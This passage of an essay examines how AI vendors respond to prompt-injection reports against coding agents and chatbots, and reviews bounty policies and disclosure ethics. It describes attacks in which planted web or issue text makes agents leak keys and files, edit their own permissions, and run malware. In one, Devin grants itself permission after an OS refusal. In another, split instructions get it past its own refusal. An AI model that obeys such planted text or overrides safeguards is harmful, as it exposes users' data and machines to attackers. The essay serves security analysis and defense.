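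Google accepts some reports about Antigravity. It asks researchers to file one if the agent runs code when the user has turned automatic execution off, according to a passage from Google's page quoted by NDevTK (2026) in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*. In 2026 Pillar Security reported that planted text could make Antigravity run code even in secure mode, its strictest setting. According to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*, Pillar filed the report on 6 January, and Google patched the flaw on 28 February and paid a bounty.

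Google made a similar distinction in responding to two researchers at Lumia Security. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) describes how Antigravity on a Mac exposed the user's login token to other machines on the network. Google fixed this in January and paid the researchers, but assigned no CVE. It dismissed their report of an attack that requires a malicious program already running on the user's computer.

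Antigravity could still leak data through images after these repairs. In June 2026, about seven months after Google listed the problem, *Faking the Pipeline* (Odson and Morris, 2026) described another attack in which a web page made Antigravity leak a developer's data through an image in the chat.

### Cognition's silence

Cognition gave Rehberger less of an answer than any of these companies. He paid $500 for a month's access to its coding agent, Devin. *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how a GitHub issue led Devin to a web page offering a "support tool", which Devin downloaded and tried to run. When the operating system refused permission, Devin granted it and tried again, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine. Users can also give Devin tasks through the messaging app Slack, in which case there may be nobody watching.

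Another attack used a tool that Cognition built to let users preview websites in progress by making part of Devin's machine reachable from the internet. In Embrace The Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, Rehberger used it to publish all the files on the machine. Devin refused at first, but complied when Rehberger split the instructions between two web pages so that neither looked especially suspicious.

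Rehberger reported these attacks to Cognition on 6 April 2025, in the same report as Devin's data leaks. Cognition acknowledged the report but gave him no other answer, even about coordinating the disclosure, before he published more than 120 days later.

With the report, he had also advised Cognition to block outgoing connections by default and to watch for signs of prompt injection when Devin visits unfamiliar sites or downloads programs. He wanted users to approve sensitive actions outside the chat, because a confirmation inside the chat depends on the model that the attacker may be controlling. He also suggested that Cognition tell customers to keep Devin off company networks, to assume that an attacker could steal any password or key stored on its machine, and to install their own security software there.

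Willison's explanation for many of the unfixed flaws, that a repair would make the tool much less useful, accounts for only part of this case. Devin needs the internet for much of its work, and an approval step would interrupt an agent that people buy to work unattended. But including the warnings and replying to Rehberger would not have made Devin less useful. Cognition had evidently considered at least one such risk, the link previews in Slack.

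### Other start-ups and xAI

Small companies can do better than this. Rehberger published three posts on flaws in the coding agent Amp and reported them all as fixed. One closely resembled the Copilot flaw, in that Amp could edit its own settings to give itself permission to run new commands. The others were a data leak through images and a weakness to invisible text, which Google had left unfixed in Gemini. Cursor was similarly responsive with its five-week repair, which also produced a CVE. But when OX Security told Cursor and Windsurf in October 2025 about outdated browser components in their editors, Cursor replied that the demonstrated crash was out of scope, and Windsurf hadn't replied by the time OX published.

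OpenHands, a coding agent formerly called OpenDevin, had much the same problems as Devin, according to Willison. Planted text could make it leak access tokens or install malware. Manus, a general-purpose agent, could expose a code editor running on its machine to the internet.

Rehberger wrote four posts about Windsurf, covering stolen keys, a leak that persisted through the agent's memory, invisible text and missing controls on outside tools. He had reported flaws to the company in May 2025, and other researchers kept finding similar ones. In October, HiddenLayer's *Data Exfiltration from Tool-Assisted Setup* (2025) described a file that made Windsurf send a project's keys to an outside server. Windsurf responded to Tenable's *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* with a partial defence, saying that the editor already asks users whether they trust a project's authors. That question helps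 when a project is obviously dubious, but much less when a trusted project contains a stranger's text.

A Windsurf flaw received a CVE in April 2026. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-33069 · Codeium · Windsurf* (2026), a malicious web page could make the editor add an outside tool and run the attacker's commands without any user action. PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)* reports that Windsurf patched it. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic declined to issue CVEs for similar behaviour in their own tools, saying that a user has to explicitly permit the change.

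Cline, an agent with more than two million downloads, still had the image leak when Rehberger wrote about it in August 2025. An attacker could use the leak to steal files from the developer's machine. That month the security company Mindgard found that Cline would also leak keys through a command it classified as safe. Mindgard reported the problem on 27 August and published it on 18 November, according to its *Cline Bot AI Coding Agent Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection and DNS* (2025). Cline didn't respond to repeated attempts to coordinate, according to Cyber Security News.

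Cline's developers had been using Claude to sort incoming GitHub issues. In February 2026, Khan's *Clinejection* showed how prompt injection in an issue could have led to tampering with Cline's official releases. Cline has since removed the sorting system. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package*, on 17 February an unauthorised person used a compromised publishing token to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Cline now publishes security advisories, and at least one of its later flaws has a CVE.

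xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, spent more time on Rehberger's reports than Cognition did, but changed no more as a result. In 2024 he reported that planted text could manipulate Grok's answers and leak users' data. Grok's standing instructions included the user's name, handle and location, so an attacker could write text that affected only one person or one country. For several weeks he answered xAI's questions about severity, impact and how an attack would reach its victim. The company then closed every report as "Informational", and he published in December. Willison's verdict was that xAI didn't seem to be taking the problem seriously.

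## Whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability

OpenAI closed Rehberger's report on planted memories as a model safety issue. The disagreement was over whether ChatGPT's behavior counted as a security vulnerability, though nobody disputed the behavior itself. Independent researchers are also divided on that question.

In November 2025, bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker argued in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that prompt injection is usually just the way an attack is delivered. He thinks that around 95% of the time, the real bug is what the application lets the model do after the injection. He had previously treated prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right.

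His example is an assistant that reads a user's email. An attacker can send a message telling it to put a summary of the inbox into an image address, email the summary to a stranger, or open a web page with the summary in the address. The planted text hardly changes, but each attack needs its own fix. The developer can restrict image sources to address the first, ask the user to approve outgoing messages for the second, and let the assistant open only addresses that the user supplied for the third.

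Thacker says some companies treat separate reports as duplicates because they all contain the words "prompt injection". He advises researchers to name the specific bug instead, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent". He has a financial interest in this, since he says the confusion costs him and his friends money. But users lose out too, because a company that merges the three email reports may fix one leak and leave two open.

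In the other 5% of cases, the model's answer is itself the harm. Thacker imagines an AI system that reads security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker who plants text in the logs telling the system to ignore a break-in. The only safeguard would be to have a person check everything, which would defeat the system's purpose. The 5% is Thacker's estimate, and the true share must depend on the product. Rehberger's Grok reports included both kinds of problem. xAI could have closed the data leak in the app, but stopping planted text from changing an answer would have been much harder.

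Thacker's friend Daniel Miessler disagreed. In *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (2025), he compares an AI application to the Pope, whose job requires him to walk among thousands of people. That makes the Pope vulnerable, even if he accepts the risk. Miessler also points to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and a poorly written program runs them. The security industry calls that a vulnerability, and it has the same cause as prompt injection, a failure to separate commands from data.

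The SQL comparison is the better of the two, but it also supports Thacker's argument. Programmers stop SQL injection by changing the application to send commands and data to the database separately. Miessler admits in a note that this separation isn't possible in human language. So a report of SQL injection identifies code that the company can change, while a report of prompt injection alone doesn't. Miessler also concedes that bounty programmes need to see a specific attack and its impact, so he and Thacker would probably handle most reports the same way.

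They disagree more about whether the model's remaining weakness is a vulnerability once engineers have closed a leak. Miessler wants companies to keep treating it as one, because people who dismiss a risk as inherent stop looking for better designs. OpenAI's record supports him. After partly fixing the image leak in ChatGPT's web app, it released two new apps with the same leak. The model still followed planted instructions, so every new app that loaded images gave attackers another way to extract data.

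### The vendors' case

The companies have good reasons to refuse many of these reports. Nobody can patch a model so that it never follows planted text, and Miessler writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him a solution would require a fundamental advance in computer science. An attacker can reword any text that a company blocks, so a company that paid for every successful injection would keep paying for new versions of a weakness it already knows about. The companies have also warned their customers about this weakness, and customers can decide which files, passwords and websites an agent may reach.

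In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google separates security vulnerabilities, which have a loophole to fix, from abuse risks, which "are often inherent to product features". It says such features usually need protections against large-scale misuse, and that switching them off is often the wrong answer.

Bounty staff are also overloaded. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). That October, Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports for its open-source bounty because invalid AI-generated ones had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). Miessler says many bounty hunters add to the load by reporting prompt injection without explaining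 how an attacker could use it.

These arguments are a fair defence of leaving the model as it is, but they don't justify leaving a leak open when an engineer can name a change to the application that would stop it. Anthropic fixed Claude Code by correcting a list of commands, without needing a better model. It first rejected the Files API report as a model safety issue, but that leak came from a network rule that let Claude upload files to anyone's account, which could also be fixed without a better model.

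A company also need not worry about endless variants if it pays once for each missing control, however many texts can exploit it. Anthropic's bounty policy already has a similar rule, under which several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn one bounty. That is sensible if the cause is, for example, a missing check on image addresses. But if the triager records the cause as "prompt injection", Thacker's three email bugs earn only one bounty.

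Warnings also have limits, because customers can only restrict access that they know about. A user who had read the warnings about prompt injection would probably not have guessed that the "Package managers only" setting allowed uploads to a stranger's account.

The companies have a stronger case when the only effective change would remove the feature, as with Claude's computer use. It is then reasonable for a company to ask customers to isolate the machine, provided it does so clearly.

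### What vendors put in their policies

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, examines how AI companies' published policies handle the question. The three researchers selected 264 vendors from product lists kept by the market research company Gartner and collected 168 documents on how to report a flaw. They sorted the passages about AI by subject and by whether the vendor accepted or excluded each type of flaw. They compared the policies with 320 publicly reported AI incidents and 260 academic papers.

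They found no reporting channel, not even a contact address, for 36% of the vendors. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws, and among those vendors, whether a flaw was in scope depended heavily on its name. All 17 mentions of unauthorised data access or faulty authorisation put the flaw in scope. Ten mentions of prompt injection put it in scope and four excluded it, while three mentions of jailbreaking put it in scope and eight excluded it. Yet prompt injection can also cause unauthorised data access, as when planted text makes an assistant send out someone's email. A researcher who describes that effect, as Thacker advises, is therefore more likely to fit the rules.

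The best argument for excluding AI flaws is that vendors can't patch them, but only two vendors, including OpenAI, gave it. Vendors more often gave weaker reasons. Eight wrote that such flaws had too little demonstrable impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, and five that nobody could reproduce the attacks consistently.

The comparison with incidents is less informative about prompt injection, because most of the public incidents involved problems such as false or toxic content, while the policies and academic papers focused on technical flaws. Vendors also started addressing AI flaws in their policies after academics had started studying them.

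The counts for individual flaw types are small, and a company's policy doesn't always predict what it will do. Piao and colleagues list Cursor among the vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws, but Cursor has fixed prompt injection attacks, including the one Rehberger reported. Their data end in August 2025, before OpenAI and Google introduced new programmes.

### The four largest vendors' rules

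On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty that covers indirect prompt injection. It accepts attacks in which someone else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive data or do something harmful. The attack has to work at least half the time, and jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI created the programme for risks that matter "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability", so a researcher can now earn a reward for a prompt injection that OpenAI doesn't class as a vulnerability.

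The 50% threshold spares OpenAI's staff from chasing attacks they can't reproduce. But an attacker who can plant text on thousands of pages could do a lot of damage with an attack that works one time in ten. OpenAI considers reports of flaws outside its list if they include a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This is close to Thacker's test. In November, OpenAI raised its rewards for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

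Microsoft classifies prompt injection by its effect. In its severity table as of June 2026, an injection that steals another user's data, or acts with that user's privileges, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. The entry cites Rehberger's work from 2023. In its AI bounty rules of November 2024, Microsoft offered between $4,000 and $30,000 for flaws at these two levels in its Copilot assistant and Bing's generative search. In February 2025 it covered more Copilot products and added awards of up to $5,000 for flaws of moderate severity. It normally pays nothing for injections that affect only the attacker, or for flaws that it addresses only by updating the documentation.

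The March 2025 version of Google's abuse rules covers injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account or assets. It also covers injections into tools whose output is used in decisions that directly affect victims. It excludes jailbreaks in a user's own session and problems Google already knows about. In October 2025 Google launched a separate programme for AI products. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $20,000 for attacks that modify a victim's account or data and up to $15,000 for stealing sensitive data. Google's examples, reported in OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door.

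Anthropic does not mention prompt injection in its public bounty policy of 7 May 2026. The programme covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and excludes issues with "model content and responses", such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. Someone who uses planted text to make Claude upload a user's files could read the policy as either covering or excluding the attack. One more sentence in the policy could have settled this. Anthropic had wrongly rejected the Files API report over the same ambiguity six months earlier.

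Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation, while Microsoft usually pays nothing for such a report. The reward therefore depends partly on how the company chooses to respond. If it responds with a warning, the researcher earns little or nothing, even if a code change was possible.

A bounty doesn't guarantee that users hear about the flaw either. The researcher Aonan Guan used prompt injection to steal keys and other secrets through AI agents made by Anthropic, Google and GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Anthropic paid $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so people on older versions had no warning.

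*Program Scope*, from the third-party bounty programme 0DIN, gives a clearer rule. Researchers file a report under applications if the injection lets them read, write or run something without authorisation, and under models if it only affects the model's output.

### The Challenger comparison

Rehberger also criticizes more generally how companies live with a risk they have accepted. His essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, which Willison discussed in December 2025, takes its title from a term coined by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster. On earlier space shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, and NASA gradually came to treat the damage as acceptable. In January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died.

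Rehberger thinks AI companies are making the same mistake. They know that a model may follow an attacker's text, but they let it take increasingly consequential actions, and some drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. He writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Willison shared the worry. At the time, he knew of no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm, and he wondered whether anyone would care without one.

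The lack of known losses was some evidence that attacks were unlikely. Millions of people had used these products by then, and if prompt injection had been an easy way to make money, some large thefts would probably have come to light. How likely an attack is should affect how urgently a company treats it, and Google sets its abuse rewards by probability as well as impact.

But the evidence was weak, because this kind of theft is easy to miss. The person who asked for a summary of a page about garden sheds would have seen a summary and perhaps a broken picture. Piao and colleagues similarly note that technical flaws may be missing from their incident data because companies fixed them quietly or nobody detected the attacker. The products had also changed. Two quiet years of chatbots are little evidence that an agent is safe when it can run commands and holds a company's login keys. And unlike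 the cold that makes a rubber seal fail, an attacker will deliberately look for the weakest product.

A report like Rehberger's is the closest equivalent AI companies have to NASA's damaged seals, because it records a failure that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A company that closes such a report without changing anything isn't necessarily normalising deviance, since it may have good protection elsewhere. A company that drops a human check isn't necessarily relying on luck either. Anthropic compared auto mode with human testers before making it the default. The criticism fits Antigravity better, because Google kept offering the product for months with data leaks that the company had publicly acknowledged.

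### What researchers should publish

If nobody can fix prompt injection in the model, it is less obvious why researchers should report it privately. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, an April 2025 essay on the security blog mbgsec, argues against doing so. It argues that successful injections demonstrate a design choice, because an attacker who takes control of an agent can do anything the agent can do for its user. According to the essay, when a vendor blocks one attack text and announces a fix, another text will work, often on the same day, and customers feel safer than they are. The essay recommends that defenders share attack texts publicly as soon as they can, as they do with malware, and that disclosure to vendors concern the agent's architecture.

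By that standard, most of Rehberger's reports still belong in coordinated disclosure, since they describe a missing check or an open network route. The malware comparison is also an argument against sharing everything at once. Although nobody expects Microsoft to fix viruses, it does fix the Windows vulnerabilities they exploit, and researchers report those privately.

Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes about AI security, agreed that nobody can patch these attacks, but concluded in November 2025 that publishing successful prompts therefore only helps attackers, who can vary them until one gets through. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, answered that people had made the same objection to Metasploit, a public toolkit of ready-made attacks. He thinks defenders need to see how attacks work, that even halving the risk is worthwhile, and that serious attackers can already generate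 such prompts automatically.

Miessler works in AI security, so he has a professional interest in the answer. His evidence is also thin. He had his own AI system research whether publishing attack tools helps defenders more than attackers, and he describes the results as mixed, though leaning towards defenders. More practically, he says the testers he knows publish techniques but hold back the exact texts that worked against their clients. Rehberger has also sometimes described an attack but withheld the payload.

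Miessler accepts that Cox would have a stronger case if attack texts were like zero-days, flaws that attackers can exploit before a fix exists. Researchers keep zero-days private to give the vendor time to fix them. That is a good reason to wait while a company is changing its application, but a much weaker one once it has declined to change anything. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to disclose nothing about a vulnerability until it confirms in writing that they may. The policy has no explicit exception for reports Anthropic has rejected. A researcher whose report was closed as Informative could fairly reply that the request doesn't apply, because Anthropic itself decided that the report didn't describe a vulnerability.
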